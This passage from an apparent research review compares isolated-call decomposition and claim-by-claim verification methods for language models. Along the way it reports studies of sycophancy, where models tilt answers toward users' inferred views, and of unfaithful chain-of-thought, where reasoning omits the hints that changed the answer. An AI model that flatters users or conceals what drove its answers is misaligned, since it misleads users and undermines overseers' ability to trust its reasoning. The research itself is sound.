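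The researchers did not believe that isolation had made the model more independent, although its independence appeared to triple. They thought it more likely that the model had tried to please the user and failed because its subquestions left out the user's views. In these tests the model openly reasoned about who the user was and tried to give an answer that suited them. Since its sycophancy was not hidden, a drop in sycophancy is little evidence that its reasoning became more faithful.

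Leaving out information looked like an improvement here because the information was about the users' politics. If they had mentioned a nut allergy instead, the same omission would have led to some unsafe recipes.

Later work supports the link between sycophancy and information about the user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), participants compared political explanations that models wrote with and without context about them. The more accurately a model inferred a participant's views, the more the context tended to tilt its explanation toward those views. Withholding the context removes this tilt, but it also removes any useful information the context contained.

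The same problem arises when researchers change the model instead of its input. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes removing a tiny set of weights that support sycophancy. The models deferred to users much less and kept most of their abilities, but they also responded less to other information, including corrections from reliable sources. Deferring to a user and learning from one seem to rely on some of the same mechanisms, so a method that lowers sycophancy also needs to be tested for whether it makes the model less responsive to other information.

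### Reasoning models since 2025

The 2023 model reasoned only when a prompt told it to. Newer reasoning models are trained through reinforcement learning to reason at length before they answer, and this has made them mention some influences on their answers more often. Chua and Evans added a line to exam questions saying that a Stanford professor favored a particular option. When this changed DeepSeek-R1's answer, the reasoning described the professor's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model. When a user asked "Are you sure?" and the answer changed, hardly any model, reasoning or not, mentioned the user's question as the reason.

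Young tested 12 reasoning models and found that when a planted hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time. This rate depends heavily on the hint and the scoring method. It was 53.9% when the hint was a professor's opinion and 35.5% when it was a false claim that the model had given the same answer before. A second scoring method gave an overall rate of 82.6% on the same responses. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% here, compared with 59% in the earlier test. By a rough keyword count, about 88% of thinking texts referred to the hint but only 29% of final answers did, so a user who reads only the answer will usually miss the acknowledgment.

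If a model writes that it is choosing D because a professor chose it, its reasoning is faithful even though its answer is biased. Keeping the professor's opinion out of the call could still improve the answer, but it would improve faithfulness less because the model already discloses the influence.

The closest recent equivalent of the mistake test gave less encouraging results. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) started the reasoning of 12 open reasoning models with a plausible but flawed argument for an answer the model would not otherwise have given. They counted a case as faithful if the output was consistent, with any change of position explained, and if the flawed argument had altered the later reasoning or the answer. By that standard, 49.7% of cases were unfaithful. Models did worst on code and mathematics, where they often corrected the error without mentioning it.

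Under the second condition, as in the 2023 test, a model fails if it openly spots the flaw and returns to its original answer, although most people would want it to do that. But Han and colleagues report that incoherent outputs were the main cause of failure, so this drawback doesn't account for the result. They also found that adding reinforcement learning after ordinary fine-tuning on examples lowered the share of faithful cases from 60% to 46% in one family of models and from 61% to 51% in another. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), which judges individual pieces of reasoning, likewise found that more than 15–25% were unfaithful even in the strongest models it covers.

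None of these studies compares isolated calls with a single call. Searches of recent preprints found no repeat of the 2023 comparison on reasoning models, though one may exist. Some newer methods borrow part of the idea by withholding the text most likely to mislead the model, without splitting the question. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) describes Self-Blinding, a technique from Christian and Mazor in which a fresh copy of the model evaluates a decision before seeing context that might bias it. In Thinking-in-Bets itself, the same agent writes down its claims, evidence and confidence before it reads the user's next message. Other methods, such as *Cross-Context Review* (2026), have a fresh session review finished work. These methods should lose less context than splitting the question would, provided somebody can tell in advance which text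 is most likely to mislead.

The 35% threshold probably doesn't apply to current models. In 2023, a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy more with chain of thought than with few-shot prompting, but less than with zero-shot prompting. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that chain of thought now usually reduces sycophancy in final answers, although it sometimes introduces sycophancy or supplies a respectable-looking argument for it. If a wrong suggestion lowered chain of thought's accuracy by less than 13.4 points and the other 2023 figures stayed the same, isolated calls would be less accurate than chain of thought even if every user suggested a wrong answer. It isn't clear that the drop is that small for reasoning models. Young's hints, though blunt, still moved the models to the suggested wrong answer in 20% to 45% of runs, depending on the model.

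## Least-to-most prompting, which passes earlier answers on

In factored decomposition, a later call receives an earlier answer only if the model writes it into the subquestion. A year before Anthropic's experiment, researchers at Google tried a method in which every call also receives the earlier subquestions and their answers. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) described it in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They took the name from educational psychology, where it means a graded series of prompts that help a student learn a skill. The method beat chain of thought by a wide margin on artificial tasks with long inputs, but only slightly on school mathematics.

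The error analyses in the least-to-most prompting paper show that a model can get every part right, have all the context, and still combine the parts incorrectly. The researchers did not test what happens when a call lacks information it needs.

### How the answers accumulate

The model first splits the problem into a list of easier subproblems. A program then sends these to the model one at a time. Each prompt contains a few fixed examples, the subproblems solved so far with their answers, and the next subproblem. The program sends the original problem last.

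One task is to join the last letters of the words in a list, so that "think, machine, learning" gives "keg". In the first solving call, the model receives only "think, machine" and answers "ke". In the second, it receives that exchange and the full list, states that the first two words give "ke", and adds the "g" from the end of "learning". A list of 12 words takes 11 such calls, with the first joining two letters and each later call adding one.

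With chain of thought, a single call receives the whole list, writes out all 12 last letters and joins them at once. The final call in least-to-most prompting receives the same list, along with earlier answers that save the model from repeating work but add no new facts.

The procedure for GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, was different and amounted to chain-of-thought decomposition. After one worked example about two girls counting their apples, the model wrote the subquestions and their answers in a single call. A follow-up request then obtained the final number.

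### Large gains on long inputs

The table gives the percentage of correct answers from code-davinci-002, a model in OpenAI's GPT-3 family. SCAN tests whether a model can translate commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions, here JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK. In its length split, the test commands translate into longer action sequences than the training commands do.

| Task | Chain of thought | Least-to-most | Difference |
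|---|---|---|---|
| Last letters, 4 words | 84.2 | 94.0 | +9.8 |
| Last letters, 12 words | 31.8 | 74.0 | +42.2 |
| SCAN, length split | 16.2 | 99.7 | +83.5 |
| GSM8K, all problems | 60.87 | 62.39 | +1.5 |
| GSM8K, 2 steps | 76.68 | 74.53 | −2.2 |
| GSM8K, 5 or more steps | 39.07 | 45.23 | +6.2 |

Longer prompts don't explain the gains from least-to-most prompting. On 12-word lists, it scored 74% with a two-example prompt, while chain of thought scored only 38.4% with an eight-example prompt more than four times as long. On SCAN, both methods used the same 14 examples of translated commands.

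The overall gain on GSM8K could easily be due to chance, since the test has only about 1,300 problems. Zhou and colleagues also tried a more elaborate version with separate prompts for decomposing and solving, and with several examples written for this kind of problem. It scored 68.01%, against 68.61% for chain of thought with comparable examples. Every solving prompt in that version began with the full text of the problem, so using separate calls lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points when each call had all the facts.

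### Most errors arose in joining the parts

Zhou and colleagues examined 20 of the failures on 12-word lists and counted 21 mistakes. In 19, the model dropped or added a letter while joining, and it misread the last letter of a word in only one. For instance, it joined "dte" and "w" into "dte". In a ten-word list, it joined "nlenroees" and "t" into "nlenroeast". With chain of thought, it listed the letters n, e, s and n correctly and then wrote "ness". The last two results contain common English letter strings, so the model may have produced a familiar sequence instead of following the instruction.

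Because each call builds on the previous answer, a mistake usually survives to the end. If each call succeeds with probability *r*, the accuracy on a list of *n* words should be about

$$A(n) = r^{\,n-1}$$

The published scores fit this well. They imply that *r* is about 98% for 4 words and 97% for 12, so a single call was almost as reliable late in a long list as in a short one. The model got more long lists wrong mainly because it had more chances to make a mistake.

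On the SCAN length split, code-davinci-002 made 13 errors, and it had decomposed the command correctly in all 13 cases. Six errors came from misapplying "twice" or "thrice". In SCAN, "run around right" means turning right and running four times, so "run around right thrice" needs 12 repetitions, but the model wrote 9. In the other seven, it treated "after" as "and". Given "walk around left thrice after walk twice", it translated both halves correctly but put them in the wrong order.

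None of this is context loss, because the final call had the subanswers and the word that showed how to connect them. A wrong final answer built on correct subanswers is therefore weak evidence that an isolated call lacked information. Anyone counting cases of context loss first has to rule out that the final call failed to combine the subanswers correctly.

Passing answers on can also pass on errors, as in an example from DROP, a test that asks for counts and calculations based on a passage. The passage said that 2.18% of a town's residents were of two or more races. The first call wrongly added the figure for another category and got 5.82%. Asked next what percentage were *not* of two or more races, the model took 5.82% as given and answered 94.18%, although the correct figure was still in the prompt. An isolated call that received only the passage and the second question would have had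 no wrong answer to copy.

On GSM8K, the weak point was decomposition. Zhou and colleagues found that the model could eventually solve almost every problem it had failed once a person supplied a good decomposition. They give no count, and they concede that knowing how to break down such a problem more or less amounts to solving it. Still, the finding places the difficulty in the decomposition step, which was given the whole problem. The same was true of the 2023 transcript about vampires, where the subquestions turned to folklore.

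### Parts that mean the same thing everywhere

SCAN suits decomposition unusually well because "walk twice" always translates to WALK WALK, whatever surrounds it. A few months later, an overlapping team (Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) wrote in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* that researchers had applied least-to-most prompting only to tasks like SCAN, whose parts can be translated without their context.

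Their counterexample comes from CFQ, a test in which a model turns English questions about films into database queries. In a question that mentions an "art director and editor of M0", where M0 stands for a particular film, "art director" has to become a relation between a person and that film. In another question, which asks what was produced by an art director whom two companies employed, the same words become a standalone job description. No model, however capable, could choose the right translation from "art director" alone.

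Drozdov and colleagues therefore replaced the fragments with a series of complete but simpler sentences, such as "What was directed by M3", and kept the earlier translations in the prompt. They also picked worked examples whose structure resembled the question's. Their method got 95% of CFQ right, while the best previous systems scored below 91% with about a hundred times as much training data. Because several things changed at once, we can't tell from the score how much the added context contributed. The art director example is more useful because it shows when a fragment is unsafe to send alone.

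### Methods that pass on less

Other researchers tried more isolated designs in the same year. *Successive Prompting for Decomposing Complex Questions* (Dua, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) alternates between a call that writes the next subquestion and a call that answers it. *Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) sends each kind of subtask to a separate prompt with its own examples, much as a program calls functions. *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) splits each step of a logical argument into choosing the relevant facts and drawing a conclusion from them.

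| Method | What the call that does a step receives | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Least-to-most prompting | Current subproblem, earlier ones and their answers, and the text of any word problem or passage | At most, parts of the problem that come later |
| Successive prompting | Passage and current subquestion | Original question, earlier answers |
| Decomposed prompting | Current subquestion, with source paragraphs in reading tasks | Original question, earlier answers |
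| Selection-inference | A few selected facts | Original question, all other facts, earlier steps |

In the middle two methods, an earlier answer can still enter through the wording of a subquestion, as in factored decomposition.

Successive prompting can lose context even when every answering call has the source. In one example, a passage says that Korean immigrants left the port of Chemulpo in 1905, then took a train to Veracruz and sailed on from there. The question is which port they left first. A version of the system that Dua and colleagues had trained for the task asked when the immigrants left each port, and got 1905 both times. A calculator then tested whether 1905 was less than 1905, found that it was not, and returned Veracruz. The passage gave the order of the departures, but the subquestions asked only for years, so the calculator never received that order.

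Narrower questions also helped in successive prompting. Asked how many field goals two teams had kicked in the first half, a model using chain of thought listed goals from the whole match. With successive prompting, the model first asked for the goals in the first half and correctly counted three. On DROP, the small model GPT-J scored 31.9 with successive prompting and 27.6 with chain of thought, out of 100 on a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words. Without the calculator, successive prompting scored 29.9, so nearly half the gain came from the calculator rather than from how the model received its questions.

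Khot and colleagues came closer to a fair test of separate calls. They had a GPT-3 model pick out a letter, such as the third, from each name in a list and join the letters. One version did this in separate calls, and another wrote out the same procedure in a single call. With separate calls, accuracy stayed close to 100% as the lists grew from three names to five, while single-call accuracy dropped noticeably. Each separate call had all the context it needed, because a question such as "what is at position 3 in this list?" is complete as it stands. Khot and colleagues attribute the gain to the room that separate prompts leave for examples of each subtask, so it may not have come from hiding the rest of the problem. They found a few errors in the separate calls, including one where the model ran five letters together despite an instruction to put spaces between them.

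Khot and colleagues also raised accuracy on a sample of GSM8K from 36% to 50.6%, with reasoning no better than before, by adding a second call that never received the question. This call read the written reasoning and gave the final answer. Researchers had usually extracted answers with a script that looked for the words "answer is", which failed whenever the model phrased its answer differently.

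Selection-inference withholds the most context. If the question is what Emily is afraid of, the inference call receives only the facts that Emily is a wolf and that wolves are afraid of mice. The model concludes that Emily is afraid of mice, and the program adds this to the known facts for the next round. On ten sets of logic problems, a 7-billion-parameter model got 58.75% right this way, 41.32% with chain of thought and 2.94% when it answered directly. A model 40 times larger got 44.03% right with chain of thought.

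Accuracy was 17 points higher than with chain of thought even though the inference call wasn't given the question. But the problems suited this design, because they consisted of short sentences that make sense alone and the text contained every fact required. The selecting call could only choose among the given facts, whereas a model using chain of thought can invent some. In one example, the question was about a lion's color, and the first round produced the conclusion that swans are often gray. Without the question, the inference call had no way to detect that this conclusion was useless. The next selecting call did have the question and could choose facts about lions, so withholding it from the inference call wasted one step.

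When Creswell and colleagues trained separate models for selection and inference, the inference model soon exceeded 99% accuracy. Selection remained harder, particularly choosing the first facts for a long proof, because that requires a plan. Isolation made inference very easy because the selection call, which had the full context, handled the difficult decision of what to pass on.

### What later models have made of these tests

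Dua and colleagues warned that the right size for a subquestion depends on the model, and that newer models might answer such questions without any decomposition. Newer models can now do this on GSM8K. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that researchers consider the benchmark saturated and blame the remaining errors on faulty answer keys, although some of those errors were real model failures. A 1.5-point gain on GSM8K from a 2022 prompt therefore has no practical value today.

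Long chains of simple steps still trouble small models. In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four open models, including Qwen2.5-7B, on seven tasks, one of which was last-letter joining. Accuracy fell as the number of steps grew, and one or two kinds of mistake per task accounted for most errors. In a puzzle with 50 actions by named people, 78.6% of Qwen's errors came from recalling a wrong name. Switching off a single attention head, a component that carries information from one part of a text to another, often restored the correct continuation. In these cases the model had the information but a competing internal signal suppressed it, so sending more context would not have helped.

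SCAN's length split remains hard for models that learn the task from its training examples. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes a specialized system that gets 99.59% of SCAN right, while ordinary transformers trained on SCAN still fail on longer commands. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026), reinforcement learning beat ordinary fine-tuning on the length split, but accuracy with both methods declined once the correct output passed about 26 actions. These experiments test what a model learns from short examples, so they don't show how well a leading model of 2026 would do if it were given the rules and a long command.

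## Checking a draft claim by claim in separate calls

Separate calls can also check an existing answer. In 2023, two teams published methods in which a model breaks a draft into small questions or claims and handles each one in its own call. With the models of the time, both methods caught errors that a single call had missed. The isolated calls did not include the draft or the other claims, but isolation did not remove documents they needed, as it removed the policy page in the coat example. Later tests suggest that a checker can usually manage without the draft but does badly without evidence. They also show that a checker given one claim at a time misses errors in how the claims fit together.

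### Four versions of Chain-of-Verification

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) used Llama 65B, a long-obsolete open-weight model. The model drafted an answer, wrote questions to expose mistakes in the draft, answered those questions, and revised the draft. It had no documents or search engine, so every check relied on what it had learned in training.

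In an example with ChatGPT, the user asks for politicians born in New York City, and the draft includes Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. When asked where each was born, the model answers Chicago, Queens and Boston. It then removes Clinton and Bloomberg from the list.

The researchers compared four versions that differ in what is in the model's context when it answers the check questions. They took the term "factored" from Radhakrishnan and colleagues. The last two columns show a factuality score for biographies and the share of correct names in lists.

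| Version | What the answering call receives | Biographies | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft without checks | – | 55.9 | 0.17 |
| Joint | Original question, draft, all check questions and the answers so far | 60.8 | 0.29 |
| Two-step | All check questions and the answers so far | – | 0.36 |
| Factored | One check question | 63.7 | 0.32 |
| Factor-plus-revise | One check question; another call then compares the answer with the draft | 71.4 | – |

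In every version, the call that revises the draft receives the draft along with the questions and answers.

The biography score comes from FactScore, a program that splits a text into short facts and has a language model check each against reference material. Hiding the draft from the answering calls raised the score by 2.9 points. Adding the cross-check, a call given both the draft and an answer, raised it by another 7.7. The revising call already had the same information, but it seems to have missed conflicts unless another call flagged them.

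The biographies also became shorter. Drafts averaged 16.6 facts, compared with 11.7 for the factored version and 12.3 for the cross-check. Multiplying these by the scores gives roughly 9.3 supported facts in a draft, 7.5 with the factored version and 8.8 with the cross-check. Unsupported facts fell from roughly 7.3 to 4.2 with the factored version and 3.5 with the cross-check. The factored version therefore removed some correct material along with the errors, and the cross-check seems to have saved part of it.

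A cross-check can still fail if the question asks about something other than the claim. In an example from Dhuliawala and colleagues, the draft says that a war followed the American annexation of Texas in 1845. The check question asks when Texas seceded from Mexico, and the answer is 1836. According to the paper, the cross-check should detect an inconsistency, but both dates are right because Texas broke away from Mexico nine years before the United States annexed it. The isolated call answered its question correctly, and the mistake came from the call that wrote the question with the whole draft available.

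### Lists that lost correct names

The list test had 56 questions, such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?", with answers from the Wikidata database. Drafts averaged 0.59 correct names and 2.95 wrong ones. Two-step checking reduced these averages to 0.38 and 0.68, removing more than a third of the correct names and about three quarters of the wrong ones. Dhuliawala and colleagues call the loss of correct names relatively small.

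The two-step version beat the factored one by 0.36 to 0.32, but the difference is only about six wrong names across all 56 Wikidata lists. On a harder set of lists, taken from Wikipedia categories, the factored version led by 0.22 to 0.21. So there is no sign that hiding the check questions from one another helped once the draft was hidden. Hiding the draft looks more useful. Although the Wikidata lists were so short that the differences between versions there could be chance, the factored version beat the joint version on all four tasks: both kinds of list, biographies and short factual questions.

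About 17% of the names in the drafts were correct, while the model answered about 70% of single questions about those names correctly. The tasks differ, so this gap can't be attributed to isolation alone. To write the list, the model has to come up with people born in a given city, while a check question only requires it to recall where a named person was born, which is probably easier whether or not the draft is in view.

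The 70% does help to explain why correct names disappeared. Suppose it applies equally to correct and wrong names, that the revising call deletes every name whose check disagrees with the requested city, and that a faulty check of a wrong name always repeats the draft's mistake. The share of correct names in the revised list should then be

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.59}{0.7 \times 0.59 + 0.3 \times 2.95} \approx 0.32$$

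This matches the factored version's precision. The predicted 0.41 correct names per list is also close to the 0.38 that remained. The assumptions are crude, but faulty checks alone could account for most of the lost names. When the draft and the check disagreed, the model had no source to show which was right.

The wording of a check question can also reintroduce the draft's error. A yes-or-no question such as "Was this person born in Boston?" contains the claim being checked, unlike an open question such as "Where was this person born?" On the Wikipedia lists, the factored version had a precision of 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes-or-no questions. The joint version scored 0.15 with both, as one would expect if the draft was already influencing its answers. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with the claim in a yes-or-no question whether or not it was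 true.

### Factored Verification

*Factored Verification* (George and Stuhlmüller, 2023) checks summaries against the documents they summarize. A model extracts the claims from a summary, and a separate call judges each one. According to the paper's prompts, this call receives the document and one claim, and decides whether the document supports the claim. An unsupported claim counts as a hallucination even if it is true.

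When the checker was the base version of GPT-4, they took the probability it gave to the word "Yes" as the probability that the claim was supported. They then multiplied the probabilities for all *n* claims:

$$P_{\text{summary}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_{\text{claim}_i}$$

If a summary has twelve claims and each has a 0.95 probability of being correct, the product is 0.95<sup>12</sup>, or about 0.54. Each claim looks safe, but the summary has only slightly better than an even chance of being free of errors.

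The formula assumes that errors are independent, which George and Stuhlmüller adopted for simplicity. If one misreading of the document lay behind all twelve claims, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the true probability that all are right could be as high as 0.95. If no two errors occurred in the same summary, it would be 0.40. The product also falls as summaries get longer, to 0.29 for 24 claims at 0.95, so a fixed threshold penalizes long summaries even when their claims are just as reliable.

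ChatGPT did not provide these probabilities, so its verdicts counted as 0 or 1, and a single "No" was enough to reject the summary. If a checker wrongly rejected 5% of supported claims and its errors were independent, it would reject 46% of twelve-claim summaries in which every claim was supported.

They tested the method on HaluEval, which pairs each document with two summaries, one with a subtle hallucination. On 4,000 test items, ChatGPT was right 63.3% of the time when it listed and checked all the claims in one prompt, and 71.2% of the time with separate calls. That gap is too large to be due to chance. The comparison is also more informative than most because the model had the document either way, so separate calls removed only the rest of the summary and the other verdicts. But separate calls may have helped for another reason, since the prompt for each claim asked for reasoning with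 quotations from the document, and a model checking a dozen claims in one answer may give each less attention.

Factored Verification gave the weaker model a large gain but gave GPT-4 almost none. GPT-4 scored 75.5% with chain of thought and 76.2% with Factored Verification. That difference is within sampling error, and the factored method had the advantage of a threshold set on 1,000 other items.

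### Checking the checker by hand

George and Stuhlmüller then had models summarize eight scientific abstracts at a time in answer to a research question, and ran their checker on the results. They inspected about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts themselves, and agreed with every "supported" verdict but only 66% of the "unsupported" ones. They therefore reduced the reported number of hallucinations by a third, which lowered the figure for GPT-4's own summaries from 1.26 to 0.84 per summary.

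This correction allows for false alarms but assumes that the checker missed no errors, which is less certain. If half of the hundred verdicts were "supported" and none of those were found to be mistaken, the miss rate could still be about 6%. George and Stuhlmüller also say they would probably have overlooked many of the errors without GPT-4's critiques. A "supported" verdict comes with no critique of a flaw, so they may have missed the same errors as the model.

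When contractors without specialist knowledge did the work, their agreement with one another on unsupported claims was only 38%. This figure doesn't measure how often they were right, or show whether the low agreement came from a lack of expertise, context or clear instructions.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) gives a more recent estimate of what a checker misses. In a blind review of 100 claims that an automatic verifier had accepted, an expert found 95 correct. Adjusted for how the sample was drawn, the estimated error rate among accepted claims was 3.2%, with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. All five errors were near misses, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline gives 170. By the product formula, an answer with twelve accepted claims would have about a one-in-three chance of containing an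 error.

Claim-by-claim critiques helped models correct their summaries. When GPT-4 tried to find and fix its own errors without them, the number of detected hallucinations rose from 1.55 to 2.13 per summary. Revision with the separate critiques lowered the reported number for GPT-4 from 1.26 to 0.69. However, the same method wrote the critiques and counted the remaining errors, so some of the improvement may come from wording that was more likely to pass the check.

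### Withholding a draft and withholding evidence

An isolated call in Chain-of-Verification doesn't receive the draft, while one in Factored Verification doesn't receive the rest of the summary. Isolation doesn't remove evidence in either method, because Chain-of-Verification had no documents and Factored Verification supplied the document every time. In the coat example, by contrast, the call didn't receive the policy page it needed as evidence.

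Good's theorem makes the difference clearer. A summary that a model writes from a document adds no evidence to what the document contains. An ideal reasoner who has the document gains nothing from also seeing the summary, except perhaps some saved work, but can lose a great deal by seeing only the summary.

George and Stuhlmüller's work on scientific abstracts was a partial exception. To save money, they gave each call only the abstracts cited in the sentence it was checking. This is enough to check what one study found, but not to check a sentence such as "none of the other studies measured memory", which depends on abstracts that the call did not receive.

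Hiding a draft helps because models have trouble ignoring a bad one. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models incorrect solutions to hard problems and told them to check these before solving the problems themselves. One wrong draft lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy by 33 percentage points, averaged over four sets of competition mathematics. GPT-5 lost about 3 points and Gemini 3 Pro about 2. The open-weight models still lost accuracy on most tests when told that the draft was wrong. In a number puzzle, their new attempts were closer in structure to the rejected draft than attempts made from scratch were.

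These drafts were all wrong, and the researchers had selected the problems because models sometimes failed them. Correct drafts generally improved accuracy. As with users' suggestions, the value of hiding a draft depends on how often it is wrong. The results for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro suggest that the strongest models benefit less from this.

Withholding evidence does more damage. *CLAIMGATE* (2026) describes a system that checks spoken legal and clinical claims against retrieved texts. The system made 5 serious errors on 141 test claims. Without retrieval, the same model made 20, and its accuracy was 20.6 points lower. Its answers about state traffic law were confident and often wrong.

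A checker can limit the damage by declining to answer. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, took 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated and replaced the relevant evidence with passages about other claims. Their systems declined to give a verdict on most of the claims, as the isolated calls of 2023 should have done with a reply of "Unknown", but still gave one on 7% to 14%. Some of those verdicts may have been right, since a model can remember a well-known claim.

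The clearest recent test of Chain-of-Verification supports the same conclusion. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, ran it on Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B, again without any documents. Among answers that gave a value, the error rate went from 21.7% to 18.8% for molecular formulas, from 5.8% to 6.0% for crystal structures and from 31.3% to 29.5% for a measure of a compound's energy. Another method checked the model's answers against databases and gave it the correct value whenever they disagreed. This cut errors in molecular formulas from 22% to 4%.

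Models got no formulas wrong for well-known compounds but 58% wrong for recently catalogued ones. If a model never learned a formula, asking again in a clean call cannot supply it. The check questions may also have helped little because "What is the formula of this compound?" is nearly the same as the original question, whereas in the 2023 lists the check was easier than the task.

Separate calls can each include the full draft. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) checks each claim in its own call, but the prompt includes the full response that contained the claim. Systems that grade answers against a list of criteria can likewise show the whole answer in every call and hide only the other criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does this to avoid the halo effect, in which a grader's impression on one point affects its verdict on the next. *Agreement Without Alignment*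 (2026) cites a finding that AI graders tend to agree more with people when they judge each criterion in a separate call, and also when they receive added context. Separate calls and added context are compatible as long as the context helps with the criterion being judged.

### Isolation or just more computation

Separate calls also use more computation on each claim, and the 2023 experiments did not control for this. A single call might have improved as much if the researchers had run it several times and taken a vote.

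Pavlíček and colleagues made that comparison, giving every method the same evidence. In their most elaborate procedure, two calls propose quotations for and against a claim. A third call judges what each quotation establishes, but its prompt omits which side proposed the quotation and what it was supposed to prove. A program then derives the verdict. Alone, this procedure was right on only 153 to 164 of the 300 claims, depending on the models, because it abstained on almost half. A model with 9 billion parameters was right on 186 claims by itself, and on 195 when the procedure's verdicts, where it reached one, replaced the model's own. But asking the same model five times, with the evidence in a different order each time, and taking the majority verdict gave 196 at a similar cost, so hiding the information had no advantage over repetition.

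Other researchers have tried to get the benefit of separate checks without running them every time. For an average response of 14 sentences, a widely used method called VeriScore extracts 23 claims, makes about 60 calls and searches, and takes around 100 seconds. In *VeriFastScore*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) put the response and all the evidence into one call. GPT-4o, given a few examples, missed over 70% of the claims that VeriScore had found. A small Llama model did much better after training on VeriScore's output, and its scores had a correlation of 0.80 with VeriScore's. This shows that a model can be trained to approximate the results of many calls in one, but because the researchers used VeriScore as the standard, it doesn't show that the model's verdicts are equally accurate.

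Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, also used isolated calls to produce training data. They had a model answer a trivia question, then answer a related check question without seeing its first answer. The model then answered the original question again with the check in view, and a judge compared its two answers to the original question. The researchers trained the model on records of this process so that it learned to check itself and abstain if the answers conflicted. For Gemma-2-9B, one version of the training cut the share of wrong answers from 22.0% to 9.7%, while correct answers fell only from 77.0% to 74.3%. After training, the model writes the whole check in a single call, with its first answer in view.

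### Errors that lie between claims

George and Stuhlmüller found that some of the scientific summaries wrongly suggested that two independent findings were linked. Suppose a report mentions that a town opened a cycle path in May and that hospital admissions fell in June, and a summary adds that admissions fell *because of* the path. If the call that extracts claims produces one about the path and one about the admissions, the document supports both. The product of their probabilities may be close to 1, although the summary is misleading.

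A separate call can catch the error if the claim it checks includes the causal link. George and Stuhlmüller made this more likely in their scientific summaries by treating whole sentences as claims. The checker then received links within a sentence, but links between sentences could still be lost. The product formula doesn't fix this, because at best it estimates the probability that every extracted claim is supported. A summary can meet that condition and still be wrong about how the claims are connected.

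*VeriFact* (2025) describes a manual study of 451 facts that an automatic extractor had taken from model answers. Some facts could not be understood without their context, which other methods address by rewriting each claim to stand alone. In other cases the extractor had dropped a relation of time or cause between sentences, and rewriting the remaining claims more clearly would not restore it.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test from such errors. They took summaries of television episodes and books and had a model retell the same events in a misleading order. In their example, Mike is violent toward Amy, Amy leaves, and she later goes out with John. The altered version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

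Zheng and colleagues measured how well a checker's scores separated faithful summaries from altered ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. FactScore, using GPT-4o mini to check each fact separately, scored 50.45. The same model scored 64.23 when it read the whole summary alongside the source. The researchers then kept the fact-by-fact checks but added a step that compared the order of events in the two texts, and this method scored 65.25.

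A 2026 model would probably do better than 64 when reading the whole text, but it could not do much better than chance by checking the facts one by one, because nearly all of them are true. The extra step worked because it received all the events at once, just as the cross-check in Chain-of-Verification put an answer back alongside the draft.

The same problem arises when a checker never receives the conclusion. *Grading the Graders* (2026) reports on a verifier that judged all 42 of its test cases correctly. It still failed in use, either because the model it was checking passed it the wrong subproblems or because it never received the final answer. Testing it on isolated claims would not have revealed either fault. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it reviewed that guarantees a claim's truth is preserved when the claim is split into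 parts. It adds that even a logically sound claim can mislead, because readers infer more than the words strictly imply.

Some newer checkers therefore group related claims. *EAVer* (2026) trains a model to group the claims in a response by the person or thing they are about, search once for each group if it is unsure, and judge the claims in each group together. Two claims about the same person can then share evidence. A false link between claims about different people could still go unnoticed, since those claims would usually be in different groups.

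## Claims and reasoning steps taken out of their surroundings

Checkers that verify one claim at a time, such as Factored Verification, work only if each claim means the same thing alone as it did in the text. Models can now write claims that stand alone fairly well, but each detail they add for clarity could be wrong. Reasoning steps are harder to isolate because a false statement can belong in a sound argument. Checkers given only a step's premises have usually caught more errors than checkers given the whole argument, but something with access to the whole argument had to choose those premises.

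### How a sentence changes when it stands alone

The most obvious losses involve words that refer to something elsewhere in the text. In an example from *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024), a sentence about Robert Koch and tuberculosis is split into several claims, including "The bacterium was discovered in 1882." Nobody can check this claim without knowing which bacterium it refers to, but it at least looks incomplete.

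When a claim is taken out of its text, a name shared by two people is harder to notice than an unresolved pronoun. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) describes a generated text about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson that includes the sentence "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986." Replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" doesn't show which Ann Jansson is meant, so an article about a different one can seem to confirm the claim, which is false of the footballer.

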